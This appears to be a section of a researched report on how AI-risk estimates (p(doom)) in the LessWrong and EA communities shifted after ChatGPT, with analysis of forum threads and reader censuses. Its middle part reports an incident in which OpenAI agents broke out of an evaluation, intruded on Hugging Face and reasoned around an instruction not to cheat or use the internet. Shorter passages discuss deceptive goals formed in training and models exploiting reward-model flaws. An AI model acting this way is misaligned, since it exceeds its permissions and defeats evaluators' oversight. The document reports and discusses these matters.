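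One objection was that an instruction to "dial a random phone number" and ask whoever answers is also short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger is slower than a superintelligence and knows little about the situation, whereas a language model could be part of the system and use all the system's information. That would be an advantage, but the builders would still have to make the rest of the system follow the model's advice.

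Another commenter who replied to Yudkowsky agreed that a more capable model makes human values easier to point to, but argued that this is not reassuring, because it makes other goals easier to point to as well. In the commenter's view, training favours the simplest goal that produces good behaviour, so the outcome depends on how simple human values are compared with the alternatives. Almost any long-term goal could produce good behaviour during training, because a system that understood its situation would behave well until it could safely stop. There may be far more goals of this kind than goals that match ours. The commenter did find LLMs hopeful in one respect, which was that predicting text might be an easy goal for training to find, perhaps easier than a deceptive one.

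Some members asked how anyone could know that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't in some sense hold them. They argued that if changes to training reliably change a model's behaviour, this is real evidence of control over its motives. A sceptic replied that they would accept that an exact copy of a human brain had preferences, but that current models did nothing close to what brains do. Neither side had a test that the other accepted.

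How much GPT-4 should lower someone's p(doom) depends mostly on how they had divided the problem between choosing a good goal and making an AI care about it. One commenter put choosing a good goal at less than 20% of the problem, and someone with that view could accept nearly everything Barnett wrote and remain almost as worried. Barnett was unsure how hard it is to make an AI care about the right goal and thought there was no strong evidence either way. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, conceded that he and Yudkowsky hadn't predicted such good language ability so early, and said this updated some of their models.

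A year later, Barnett restated his point more simply. He thought many LessWrong members around 2015 had expected builders to give AI a specific goal, which the AI would then pursue literally and to a disastrous extreme. Current LLMs usually follow the intention behind an instruction. He hadn't changed his mind, but he regretted writing the original so carelessly that people misread it.

### Whether training on feedback works

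Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher with a p(doom) of about 5%, made a broader case for optimism in *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023). He was responding to a podcast in which Yudkowsky had called human extinction nearly certain.

Yudkowsky often argues by analogy with evolution, which selected humans for passing on their genes but produced people who like ice cream and use contraception. Training an AI for one goal might likewise produce a system that pursues a different one. Pope thought we can learn almost nothing about AI from the analogy, because evolution could shape only how humans learn and what they find rewarding, while training changes an AI's thinking directly. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness to value, whereas an AI will probably have a concept of human values during training. People like ice cream because they ate it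 and enjoyed it, so Pope's lesson for AI developers was "don't reward your AIs for taking bad actions". Pope granted that this isn't easy, since the reward often comes from another trained model that nobody fully understands.

He also disputed Yudkowsky's picture of humanity as a tiny corner of an enormous space of possible minds. He argued that the AI systems companies could soon build would be trained with similar methods, mostly on text written by humans, so they should resemble us far more than a randomly chosen mind would. He also expected new techniques for making AI more capable to work with existing alignment methods, as they mostly had so far.

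One reader of Pope's post pointed out that he seemed to assume the people building AI were trying to align it. Someone who deliberately rewards an AI for bad actions will get a bad AI even if alignment is easy. In the EA Forum thread about 2023, ChatGPT had made one member much more optimistic about getting AI to behave reasonably in normal situations. Then a comment quoted Sherjil Ozair, who had worked on this kind of training for Google's Gemini. Ozair found that larger models got better at exploiting flaws in the model that scored their answers, so developers had to keep collecting human judgments and retraining the scorer. ChatGPT's good behavior could therefore be the result of a lot of hidden work, and larger models might need even more.

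Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, gave optimists another argument. One LessWrong member conceded that current AI might seem safe only because it was too weak to take over, but thought its written reasoning showed otherwise because it was "by and large honest". A critic replied that this was little evidence about later systems, because the habits AI picked up from human text may matter less if it keeps learning after its initial training. In another discussion, a member noticed they trusted current models mostly because the models couldn't seize power if they tried. They still found this weakness encouraging because it suggested that the first AI to transform the economy might be quite stupid in many ways, though it would be less encouraging once smarter systems followed.

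### Governments, companies and the public

Many people changed their p(doom) because of how other humans reacted to LLMs. In the EA Forum thread, one member had gone from around 30% to around 25%, mainly because GPT-4 had made governments take AI seriously. The member hadn't predicted this and thought it had surprised the governments too. Their timelines hadn't changed, since the only GPT-4 ability that really surprised them was handling more than text. They were about to join the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body, so they had a personal stake in the idea that governments could help.

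Another member moderately lowered their estimate for a similar reason. Ideas that politicians would once have dismissed had become respectable, and support from Hinton and Bengio ended this member's worry that people in AI safety might all be cranks. But the member also expected AGI sooner, which offset part of the drop. They argued that even without any surprising new ability, every year of steady progress leaves less time for an unexpected slowdown before AGI.

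DirectedEvolution saw the same public debate and became more worried. They said people had gone almost instantly from calling AI doom science fiction to saying it wouldn't happen. They were particularly disappointed in the economist Tyler Cowen. They also suspected that some rich older people would rush AI development in the hope that it would cure ageing before they died. Another LessWrong member listed bad arguments they kept hearing, such as that tractors had caused only ten years of misery. The questioner warned that anyone who raised their p(doom) each time somebody was irrational might be counting the same evidence repeatedly.

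Kokotajlo became more hopeful in 2023, in large part because of politics. He had feared that big companies would insist AGI was safe and dismiss critics as fanatics, and that governments would believe the companies until it was too late. That now seemed much less likely to him because OpenAI and others were openly discussing the danger. Some progress in alignment research also encouraged him. He still thought the most likely future was a bad one, in which governments pass rules that companies weaken or that collapse in a race with China.

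Another LessWrong member agreed that events were going better than their median prediction, but thought their p(doom) had risen. Most of their hope had rested on two especially good futures, one in which AI stopped improving before it reached human level and one in which humanity handled the risk exceptionally well. Both now seemed to be ruled out, which raised their p(doom) more than ruling out the worst futures lowered it. Kokotajlo replied that he had basically ruled out both by 2021.

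The table uses invented numbers to show how this can happen. In it, two people agree on how dangerous each kind of future is, then learn that neither the best nor the worst kind will happen.

| | Risk of catastrophe | Chance, hopeful person | Chance, gloomy person |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stalls, or humanity copes very well | 10% | 35% | 5% |
| Humanity muddles through | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Companies deny the danger and governments believe them | 90% | 15% | 35% |
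| p(doom) before the news | | 42% | 62% |
| p(doom) after the news | | 50% | 50% |

After learning the same thing, the hopeful person raises their estimate of the risk by eight points and the gloomy one lowers theirs by twelve, without either making a mistake.

### Pessimism from before ChatGPT

Some of the most pessimistic members had reached their conclusions before ChatGPT was released. In its 2024 strategy update on the EA Forum, MIRI quoted Soares's December 2020 statement that the research programme it had begun in 2017 had "largely failed". Yudkowsky posted "Death with Dignity" in April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT's release.

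In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Ladish summarised the post as claiming that humanity is very likely doomed, because alignment is extremely hard and nobody has a plan that could plausibly work. By his summary, the post also said that people should try to maximise the log odds of survival, a scale on which going from 1% to 2% is worth about as much as going from 50% to 67%, and that they should do this by thinking of their work as dying with dignity. Ladish objected to the last part, which he found demotivating and depressing.

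The post appeared on April Fools' Day, and readers argued about how much of it was a joke. In a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed, a colleague explained that the title and one answer were jokes but the pessimism was sincere. Over the years, the two men had gone from "really quite gloomy" to "even gloomier". Soares's view had fluctuated, though. In 2014 the Financial Times reported that he saw only a 5% chance of programming enough safeguards into advanced AI. He became more hopeful after a conference in Puerto Rico where important people in AI seemed cooperative and well informed, then changed his mind about the politics and the people.

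The same comment included results from a survey about a year earlier, in which five MIRI researchers had put the risk at 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%, so near-certainty was not universal even at MIRI. *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, an EA Forum post, argued that several of Yudkowsky's older beliefs about technology had turned out to be wrong or overconfident. The writer decided to publish it after "Death with Dignity", because they thought the view in that piece was wrong and would do a lot of damage if the community adopted it.

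MIRI's view of politics did change after ChatGPT. MIRI (2024) reported that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful that governments would agree to halt the most advanced AI development for a very long time. It made public communication and policy its top priority.

### Revisions in 2025 and 2026

In *My AI vibes are shifting*, which refers to events of 2025, an EA Forum member explained why they had become less worried over a couple of years. Their estimate had fallen from about 5% to about 1%, though they warned that the numbers were "vibes" and that they had written the post in about 30 minutes. Of the eleven considerations they listed, five reduced the risk in their view. AGI forecasts seemed to be moving later, which left more time for regulation. Many companies were sharing the revenue from AI, so governments might still be able to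 control them, and it might be harder for any one company to justify ever larger data centres. The public was starting to dislike AI. The fifth was that people have often predicted the end of humanity and almost always reasoned badly.

The post listed three considerations that increased the risk and three that could go either way. One of the uncertain ones was that training on human text seemed to bring AI closer to human wishes than one might expect, but a little bad training in one area, such as careless code, could make a model misbehave in many others. A commenter couldn't see how the post's reasons led to an estimate of 1%. The objection is reasonable, because going from 5% to 1% requires evidence about five times as likely in a safe world as in an unsafe one, and the post didn't estimate how strong any of its reasons were.

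The later forecasts didn't persuade everyone for long. In *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander noted that METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete were improving exponentially, at a rate that would pass human level near the early end of his own range. He called the effect of AI improving AI one of the biggest blank spots in his thinking, and said it might fizzle out for lack of computing power or "go vertical". Readers of the blog discussed a 25% chance of AGI by 2027, defined as AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. One, a software team leader, said their job had changed almost beyond recognition in 18 months and that senior engineers at their company no longer wrote code by hand. Another, who worked for a state agency, had seen no change over the same period. People's jobs may affect their timelines more than published measurements do.

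Liam Robins, the EA Forum member who went from 3.38% to 17.42% mostly by giving other forecasters less weight, published the new figure on 6 August 2026 in *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why*. He attributed part of the rise to new evidence that AI agents had improved enormously since mid-2025 and to breakthroughs by AI in mathematics and computer science. He was already bullish about AI, so these developments confirmed what he expected.

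By then the Hugging Face incident was public. According to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*, Hugging Face reported the intrusion and, five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI confirmed that its agents were responsible. 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers, had ranked loss of control over AI as the world's most pressing problem since 2016. It thought events were now confirming arguments that had once been theoretical. In Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander wrote that AI had gone from "obviously about to happen" to "has actually happened". Someone who had already been sure such an incident would happen had little reason to change their p(doom), but Alexander hoped it would persuade people who had been waiting for proof.

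One EA Forum member wrote *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*. They worked for an AI safety organisation and had read LessWrong for years, but had never quite believed the more extreme scenarios. They had put their p(doom) at 5–15%, "in a kind of emotional vibes way". They had also scoffed at the idea that an AI might decide to escape during a lab evaluation, but then OpenAI's agents did something similar.

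The attack changed several of their beliefs. They had thought current models were fairly well controlled, but one of the agents had reasoned its way around an explicit instruction not to cheat or use the internet. This also complicates the earlier argument about honest reasoning, since a model can honestly write down its plan to break a rule. They already distrusted AI companies, but were amazed by how little OpenAI seemed to know about its own agents, and that it had not slowed down after an earlier incident involving a German wiki. They had relied on society to react within five or ten years, but now took seriously the possibility that only six months to two years remained.

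They gave no new number. They called serious loss of control the default outcome if society doesn't respond, but thought it more likely than not that something would prevent it, and that the city below their plane would probably still be there in fifty years. Their p(doom) is therefore presumably below 50%, but it could have tripled or barely changed. Someone who saw only the title would probably guess too high.

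Similar posts appeared elsewhere. A blogger who had recently agreed with most points of view on AI gave "AIs are already out of control" as the first reason in *Why I've changed my view on AI in the last 3 months* (2026). In a personal post on Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators who wrote the METR and Redwood report called the attack a major warning shot, and possibly the last one. These people saw that a step they had considered theoretical could happen, and how a leading company behaved when it did. They didn't have to learn anything new about whether a superintelligence could kill everyone.

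### The bet on GPT-5

The person who started the April 2023 thread offered to bet any amount of money that GPT-5 would not kill everyone. The prediction was right, since OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and it did not kill everyone, but this should hardly affect anyone's p(doom).

Members immediately saw that anyone who took the other side of the bet couldn't enjoy their winnings. One asked for the exchange rate between dollars and whatever currency people use in the afterlife. Another offered an "even stronger bet", at any odds, that the dollar would never become worthless, which has the same problem. The fact that nobody accepts such bets therefore doesn't reveal what people believe.

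Even a bet that could pay out would have provided little evidence about who was right. Suppose a pessimist had given GPT-5 a 2% chance of killing everyone and an optimist had given it none. An observer who initially thought each was equally likely to be right would lower the pessimist's chance of being right from 50% to about 49.5% once GPT-5 proved harmless. Many worried people didn't expect GPT-5 to be the dangerous system. Kokotajlo's scenario, for example, had AI taking over in 2027. When the questioner complained that everyone was trying to stop a model only slightly better than GPT-4, a member replied that the point was to slow AI down in general, since nobody could identify the last safe model in advance.

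If every harmless model is consistent with predictions of doom, optimists can reasonably ask what evidence would count against those predictions. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) criticised Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for relying on vague theory and parables instead of evidence. They were replying to critics who accused them of doing work that would destroy the world, so they weren't neutral either.

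Bets on intermediate events avoid part of this difficulty. In 2023 Barnett offered to bet anyone who disagreed that AI would soon be able to tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as humans, and either side could win that bet and spend the money. The Hugging Face attack was a different kind of intermediate event, and it was evidence against the view that the idea of AI breaking out of a test was ridiculous, which some people had held.

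### Stated reasons and other causes

The people who answered the April 2023 thread chose to do so and probably had more to say about their estimates than the average reader, so counting the answers that went up or down would be a poor measure of LessWrong as a whole. It is also unclear whether the reasons people gave were what changed their minds. According to mako yass, many people were reacting to an improvement in LLMs that they could see coming but wouldn't discuss in public, and might not mention even if asked. Another member wanted evidence for this because they had found nobody who seemed to be referring to such an improvement.

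Social pressure may also affect estimates. An Astral Codex Ten commenter suggested that it might be why Joe Carlsmith's original estimate was only 5%. Carlsmith and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a well-known forecast of when transformative AI would arrive, both later shifted their views in the same direction as the people around them. Cotra attributed her changes largely to thinking more and talking about the subject. The commenter accused them of the motivated reasoning that most people do most of the time, not of deception. Better arguments spreading through conversation would produce the same pattern, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

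Some people had argued that even a tiny risk of extinction deserved enormous effort, because 10^35 people might live in the future. A sceptic on the EA Forum thought that p(doom) estimates tended to rise after others dismissed this argument, as if people had needed a higher estimate to keep attention on AI. The sceptic allowed that LLMs might have been the real reason for the rise.

By September 2026 it had also become easier to admit worry about AI. *AI 185 Preference Cascade*, a LessWrong news post, described people finally saying publicly what they thought about AI. In a preference cascade, people who have kept an opinion private hear others express it and join in, so someone who first announces a high p(doom) during one may have held that estimate for years.

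People can also forget what they used to think. A member who reviewed Barnett's post easily remembered changing their mind as a teenager, but found it harder to name major changes from their twenties and thirties. They suspected that similar forgetting explained the defensive replies to Barnett and the denials of what Yudkowsky's old essays had meant. Robins published both of his estimates with his reasoning, so readers can compare them, but most people in the April 2023 thread described how their p(doom) had changed without giving a figure for before or after.

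## The repeated reader surveys of LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten

A survey repeated every year has an advantage over posts and comments because nobody has to remember what they used to think. LessWrong readers have had such a survey since 2009, though with long gaps. Among other things, they give the probability that humanity will reach 2100 without a global catastrophe and a date for the singularity, a loosely defined point at which technology, especially AI, starts to improve faster than people can follow. Comparing answers from before and after ChatGPT should show how their estimates changed, but hardly anyone took the survey in the years just before ChatGPT, and the heading of the catastrophe question used to contradict its text.

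### Who runs the census and who answers it

According to *The LessWrong Community Census*, Scott Alexander started the survey and ran most of the rounds up to 2014, when 1,503 people answered. Other users later took it over. The largest round, in 2016, had 3,083 answers. People reposted it on Alexander's blog, Facebook, Twitter and Tumblr, where many members were spending their time by then. A 2017 round had software problems and got about 300 answers, and a round in 2020 got 61.

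A user who posts as Screwtape revived the census in early 2023. He organises meetups for readers of Astral Codex Ten and, as he pointed out in *2023 unofficial lesswrong census survey* (2023), doesn't work for LessWrong. One user objected that a census takes hundreds of hours of smart people's time, so somebody with little standing on the site shouldn't launch one alone. Another trusted LessWrong's own team more with personal information. Screwtape added "Unofficial" to the title, and the moderators allowed the survey on the front page.

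| Round | When people answered | Answers | Had taken an earlier census | Had not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 30 January to late February 2023 | 186 | 24.7% | 72.0% |
| 2023 | December 2023 to early January 2024 | 558 | 30.7% | 64.6% |
| 2024 | December 2024 to early January 2025 | 279 | 51.7% | 43.9% |

The remaining few percent in each round preferred not to say whether they had answered before.

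Who answers the census depends partly on where people hear about it. According to *2022 Survey Results*, Screwtape didn't advertise the 2022 census outside LessWrong because he wanted the people who would see it there. For the 2023 census, *2023 Survey Results* (Screwtape, 2024) reports that he asked several groups to announce it on different days and tracked the daily number of answers. Two podcasts mentioned it on 11 December, and LessWrong put a banner on its front page on 28 December. Each produced a similar number of extra answers, and no other announcement had a visible effect. Of the respondents, 76% had found the link on LessWrong and 17% on Discord, a chat service. Screwtape did less publicity the following December, and the number of answers halved.

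### The 2022 round came after ChatGPT

Readers answered the 2022 census in early 2023. In *2022 Less Wrong Census/Survey* (2023), Screwtape asked for comments on a draft and announced that he would open the census on 30 January 2023. He was comfortable counting answers from late January or early February towards the previous year. The census had reached the front page by 31 January, and 172 of the 186 respondents answered within a week, about two months after ChatGPT's release and more than a month before GPT-4's.

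The census has no useful figure from shortly before ChatGPT. The 2020 round had only 61 respondents, and the last large round took place more than six years before people began arguing about ChatGPT in 2023. Respondents in both the "2022" and "2023" rounds had seen ChatGPT, so comparing those rounds does not give a before-and-after measure of its effect.

The comparison is still useful for judging the effect of events in the spring of 2023. GPT-4, the letter asking for a pause and the one-sentence statement on extinction all came between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. If these events had greatly changed what LessWrong readers thought about the risk, the results of the two rounds should differ, provided that similar people answered both.

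### What the catastrophe question covers

The question is about any catastrophe before 2100 that kills more than 90% of humanity. It doesn't mention AI, so a respondent who mainly fears nuclear war or an engineered pandemic may give the same answer as one who fears AI. If a person became more worried about AI and less worried about pandemics, their answer could stay the same.

The question also leaves out some existential catastrophes, such as AI permanently taking control but leaving most people alive. Paul Christiano's estimate was more than twice as high when it included such outcomes as well as mass death.

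Screwtape noted that the answers should change a little each year even if nothing happens, because less time remains until 2100. The effect is tiny over the period covered here. If a constant yearly risk adds up to 40% from early 2023 to 2100, it adds up to about 39% from the start of 2025 to 2100.

| Round | What respondents had to estimate | Mean | Quartiles | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Chance of reaching 2100 without such a catastrophe | 59.2% | 30, 70, 88.25 | 161 |
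| 2023 | Chance of reaching 2100 without such a catastrophe | 57.6% | 30, 65, 80 | 493 |
| 2024 | Chance of not reaching 2100 without such a catastrophe | 38.7% | 10, 30, 65.25 | 236 |

The three quartiles divide the answers into four equal groups, and the second quartile is the median. In the 2023 round, a quarter of respondents answered 30% or less, half answered 65% or less, and three quarters answered 80% or less.

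Without the second column, a reader would conclude that LessWrong's estimate of the risk had fallen by 19 points in a year.

### A heading that contradicted the text

Until 2024 the question's heading was "P(Global Catastrophic Risk)", which looks like the probability of a catastrophe. Under the instructions below it, respondents had to give the probability of reaching 2100 without one. Someone who saw a 20% risk should therefore have answered 80%, but would have answered 20% if they had read only the heading.

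A respondent pointed this out while the 2022 round was open, and Screwtape replied that he believed the phrasing had stayed the same since 2012. When he published the next round's results, he acknowledged that the heading was "at odds with the description". He also said this was one of the questions he most wanted to keep identical every year, so that nobody could attribute a change in the answers to a change in the wording. By the following December he had reworded the question as the chance that humanity "will NOT make it to 2100 without any catastrophe" of that size, and he labelled the results "fixed".

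The correction was sensible, but it means that nobody can compare the 2024 mean directly with the earlier ones. To work out the risk implied by the 2023 mean, one has to guess how many people answered the heading instead of the text. Suppose that those people had the same average view of the risk as everyone else. The reported mean is then:

reported mean = share who answered the text × (100 − average risk) + share who answered the heading × average risk

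Suppose that respondents put the risk at 40.5% on average, and that 10% of them answered the heading and gave that risk, while the other 90% gave the chance of avoiding it, which would average 59.5%. The overall average would then be 0.9 × 59.5 + 0.1 × 40.5 = 57.6, which matches the reported figure.

| Share who answered the heading | Average risk implied by the 2023 mean |
|---|---|
| None | 42.4% |
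| 10% | 40.5% |
| 20% | 37.3% |
| Everyone | 57.6% |

A few misreadings pull the reported mean of 42.4% towards 50%, so the true average is lower. Nobody can correct the individual answers, because a person who wrote 80% could be an optimist who read the text or a pessimist who read the heading.

The 2024 results suggest that more people answered the text of the 2023 question than its heading. A fall in the average risk from 42.4% to 38.7% within a year, which is what happened if everyone answered the text, is much easier to believe than the fall from 57.6% implied if everyone answered the heading, especially since about half of the 2024 respondents had taken an earlier census.

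The shape of the answers also fits. In the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the median was higher than the mean, because a minority of very low answers pulled the mean down. In 2024 the median was lower than the mean. This is what should happen if similar people answer the same question turned round. Subtracting the earlier quartiles from 100 makes the resemblance clearer:

| Round | Mean risk | First quartile | Median | Third quartile |
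|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, reversed | 40.8% | 11.75% | 30% | 70% |
| 2023, reversed | 42.4% | 20% | 35% | 70% |
| 2024 | 38.7% | 10% | 30% | 65.25% |

Some people probably did answer the heading. If about one in six did so in 2023, the average risk that year would have been the same as in 2024. For 2022, about one in eleven would have had the same effect. The new wording can also be misread because it contains two negatives, and one respondent asked Screwtape for a version with none. Anyone who missed the "NOT" would have given the chance of survival. If 10% of people did that in 2024, the average risk would be about 36% instead of 38.7%.

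### How much the risk estimate moved

Respondents' average estimate of the risk rose by 1.6 points between early 2023 and the end of that year, then fell by 3.7 points over the next year. These changes are too small to be good evidence that views changed. Two random samples of these sizes, drawn from a population whose views hadn't changed, would differ by at least 1.6 points more than half the time, and by at least 3.7 points about one time in seven. The census respondents are volunteers, so the real uncertainty is greater.

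Between early 2023 and the end of 2024, the average fell from 40.8% to 38.7%. Allowing for chance in the same way, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about four. The census can't rule out a modest shift, but a very large one in either direction is unlikely unless a change in who answered concealed it.

The average did not move even though respondents had become familiar with LLMs. In the 2024 round, 59% used them at least daily and only 3% had never used one directly. If the opposite reactions in the April 2023 thread were both common among readers, many individuals could have changed their minds without changing the average.

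The spread of the answers gives a weak check on this. If worried readers had become more worried and optimists more optimistic, the answers should have moved further apart. The standard deviation, roughly the typical distance from the mean, was 31.7 points in the 2022 round, 32.9 in the next and 31.1 in 2024. Reversing the question doesn't affect this measure. So there is no sign that LessWrong readers became more polarized, though some optimists could still have become pessimists and some pessimists optimists.

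A more useful comparison would be between the risk estimates from 2016 and early 2023, since GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT all appeared between those dates. Alexander's rounds also included the catastrophe question, at one time under the heading "P(xrisk)" (existential risk). But the 2016 data file numbers its probability questions without naming them, so to plot them, Screwtape had to assume that they came in the same order as in previous years. Any estimate of the change therefore depends on that assumption and on how many people misread the question in each round.

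### The date of the singularity

The singularity question has a much better record. Screwtape found that its wording had hardly changed since the early rounds, except for the advice on when to leave the answer blank. Respondents are supposed to assume that the singularity will happen and name a year that it is equally likely to come before or after. Those who think it too unlikely to be worth dating can skip the question.

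| Round | First quartile | Median | Third quartile | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2035 | 2042.5 | 2060 | 135 |
| 2023 | 2033 | 2040 | 2060 | 397 |
| 2024 | 2032 | 2040 | 2060 | 201 |

The means are useless because a few respondents give dates in the far future. The untrimmed mean for the 2022 round was the year 9476. When Screwtape removed past dates and years with more than four digits, the mean fell to 2059, but the quartiles barely changed.

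The large change came before all three rounds. The median in the 2022 round, which people answered in early 2023, was earlier than the first quartile in 2016. The third quartile had been exactly 2150 for five rounds in a row, but in the 2022 round it was 2060, earlier than the 2016 median. Screwtape's first reaction was "Wait, what?" He suspected an error in his analysis, but older results posts contained the same figures.

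He thought the likely explanation was the progress of AI. Far less money and public attention went into AI in the five years before 2016 than in the five years before 2023. This explanation is plausible, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from ChatGPT, because AlphaZero, the program that taught itself chess and Go, and several generations of language models also appeared between 2016 and 2023. Forum members who had used GPT-3 could have brought their dates forward in 2020.

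Some of the change may also come from the much smaller group of respondents. The share of respondents who had read all or nearly all of the Sequences, Yudkowsky's founding essays for the site, rose by about ten percentage points between 2016 and the 2022 round. Screwtape guessed that fewer people had found the survey and that those who did were unusually keen on LessWrong. Such readers may have expected an early singularity all along. This probably doesn't explain the whole change, since the third quartile moved by ninety years, but the census can't separate the two causes.

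After early 2023 the dates moved much less. The median came forward by two and a half years and then stayed at 2040, which put the singularity about 19 years away at first, then 16, then 15. People tend to choose round numbers such as 2040, so the median can hide small changes in opinion. The first quartile continued to move slightly earlier, while the third quartile stayed at 2060.

Screwtape was bothered that the distance between the first and third quartiles had grown from 25 years to 28, because he thought estimates of when something will happen should get closer together as the event approaches. The disagreement could have grown because people with short timelines changed their estimates in response to new models and people with long ones didn't. The increase could also come from a small difference between the two sets of volunteers.

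About 71–73% of respondents gave a date in each of the three rounds. This share might have fallen if many more people had decided that the singularity would never come. But a blank answer is ambiguous because some people don't want to answer, as a commenter on the 2024 draft pointed out. Screwtape agreed to ask people to enter something like "N/A" if they thought the event too unlikely.

In the 2023 round he also asked when AI would be able to do the intellectual tasks that expert humans do now. The median was 2030, ten years before the median date for the singularity, so a survey's definition of the event matters a great deal when comparing timelines. Of the 425 people who answered, 31 gave 2023 or an earlier year. He tried leaving them out, but conceded that people who thought GPT already met this description had a point, given the wording.

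If anything, respondents expected short-term progress slightly too soon. In December 2023 they gave an average chance of 56% that OpenAI would release GPT-5 by the end of 2024, but it came out in August 2025. One missed date is little evidence about their judgment. Screwtape later scored the 80 people who had answered the full set of questions with checkable answers. On his scale, lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. Their average was 0.21, only a little better, and the set of questions was small and rather odd, including one about the weight of a Mars rover.

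### Whether the same people answered

The census is a repeated cross-section, a survey answered each time by whoever is willing. Its average estimate can change because different people answered, even if no one changed their mind. Only a panel, in which the same people answer the same questions each time, can show directly how many individuals raised or lowered their estimates.

Most respondents in Screwtape's first two rounds were new to the census. In the 2023 round, 349 people said they had definitely never taken it, and 166 said they had. Some of those 166 may have last answered in 2016 or earlier, so the number who took part in both 2023 surveys was probably smaller. The 2024 round had fewer respondents, but 140 of them had taken the census before.

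Respondents in the three rounds look fairly similar on the other traits that Screwtape recorded. The share who worked or studied in AI was 18% in the 2022 round, 16% in the next and 15% in 2024. About two in five had read all or nearly all of the Sequences each time, and the median respondent had been in the community for five years. The median age rose from 28 to 29 and then 31. These similarities make it less likely that a very large change in the readership hid an equally large change in opinion.

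Active membership also seems to have had little to do with the answers. In the 2022 round, the correlation between attending meetups and the answer to the catastrophe question was 0.001, or almost zero. Answers given to the heading by mistake would have weakened any real correlation, but a few of them wouldn't have hidden a strong one. So having more regular meetup attendees in a round shouldn't by itself change the average much.

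People may still leave LessWrong, or stop answering the survey, because of their views on AI. In the 2023 round, Screwtape asked whether it had been good for the world that the site had become so focused on AI alignment. The median answer was 7 out of 10, but 12% gave it 3 or less. Respondents often named AI content both as the best thing about LessWrong and as the worst. If those who disliked it later left, the remaining readers might be more worried on average without having changed their minds. This shift might not show up in any of the traits above.

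Screwtape can match some respondents' answers across rounds, because the form has a field for an ID key that people can reuse. Asked about the field in the 2024 round, he said he hadn't invented it but had kept it because it sometimes lets him compare the same person across years. He wanted to know whether people become more rational through contact with the community. His results posts for these three rounds compare yearly totals but don't include a matched comparison of the catastrophe or singularity answers.

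Other people can't easily match respondents across rounds for 2022, because Screwtape removed the ID keys from the public file to protect respondents' privacy, and about a third of respondents had asked him to leave their answers out. With even fifty matched pairs, he could count how many people had raised, lowered or kept their estimates. He would need to compare rounds with the same wording, or at least be suspicious of any answer that changed from 80% to 20%.

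The 2025 round should make this easier. In *2025 unofficial lw community census request for comments* (2025), Screwtape said he had copied the 2024 questions and changed only some of them, including a couple of the probability questions. If he kept the corrected catastrophe question, 2024 and 2025 are the first two rounds in many years in which its heading and text agree. He dropped the questions about how often people use LLMs to keep the survey short, which disappointed at least one respondent. He closed the census on 8 January 2026 and planned to publish an analysis later that month.

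### The Astral Codex Ten surveys

Alexander has surveyed his blog's readers since 2014. He received 649 responses that year and about 8,000 a year from 2018 to 2020. *ACX Survey Results 2022* reports 7,341 respondents. The number fell to about 5,980 in 2024 and was almost unchanged in 2025, at 5,975 (*ACX Survey Results 2025*). Alexander sends the survey to all email subscribers, so he depends less than Screwtape on podcasts and banners to recruit respondents.

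Alexander's surveys may be better for tracking opinions about AI, partly because they cover years that the LessWrong census missed. In 2020 the LessWrong census received 61 responses and Alexander's survey received 8,043. Any question about AI that he asked in the same form in 2020 and later therefore has a large sample from about two years or more before ChatGPT.

The size of Alexander's survey also reduces random error. For a question with the same spread of answers as LessWrong's catastrophe question, the average of 5,500 random respondents would usually be within one point of the true average. With the 236 people who answered that question in LessWrong's 2024 round, the margin is about four points. A change of two or three points would therefore be detectable only in the larger survey. But Alexander's respondents are also volunteers, and a large sample does not correct a bias in who volunteers.

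Alexander's survey even reaches more LessWrong members than the LessWrong census does. In 2025, 700 of his respondents identified fully as a "Less Wronger" or rationalist, while the LessWrong census from about the same time had 279 respondents of all kinds. In 2022 the corresponding numbers were 936 and 186. Somebody interested in LessWrong's views could therefore learn more from these respondents than from the census, as long as Alexander had asked them the right question.

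The shares of Astral Codex Ten survey respondents who identify with LessWrong and with effective altruism barely changed between 2022 and 2025. In both years 13% identified with LessWrong, and the share who "sorta" did went from 42% to 44%. For effective altruism, the shares went from 13% to 12% and from 35% to 34%. The 2025 survey had over a thousand fewer respondents, but the balance between committed members and casual readers doesn't seem to have changed much.

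In *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey*, Screwtape was willing to treat either the LessWrong or the Astral Codex Ten (ACX) survey as a reasonable approximation of "the rationalist community". This could be misleading for p(doom), because about 44% of the people in the 2025 ACX survey didn't identify with LessWrong even slightly. Similar results from the two surveys also wouldn't be independent evidence, since 48% of the people who took LessWrong's 2022 census had also taken that year's ACX survey.

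The years in these survey titles are also misleading. Alexander's "2025" survey ran around the start of 2025, so it belongs with the LessWrong census for 2024. His "2022" survey is a poor baseline for measuring ChatGPT's effect. Its results were already public in January 2023, when LessWrong users were commenting on the draft of their own 2022 census, so respondents had used ChatGPT for at most two months, and those who answered before its release hadn't used it.

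Alexander publishes the answers of everyone who agrees to share them, about 5,500 people in 2025, and invites readers to analyse them before he does. Comparing the answers about AI across years requires checking how the questions were worded each year. In 2022 Alexander changed his description of one of the political labels, and a commenter on *2022 Less Wrong Census/Survey* thought the new description was more accurate but made support for that position difficult to compare across years.

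## One-off surveys of forum readers and AI safety researchers

The LessWrong census asks about catastrophes of every kind, and too few people took it just before ChatGPT's release to give a useful baseline. Between 2020 and 2022, forum members ran three smaller surveys that asked directly about AI. Two went to people who worked on AI risk, and one was open to any forum reader. Their average estimates range from 23% to 42%, so later estimates can look higher or lower depending on which survey they are compared with.

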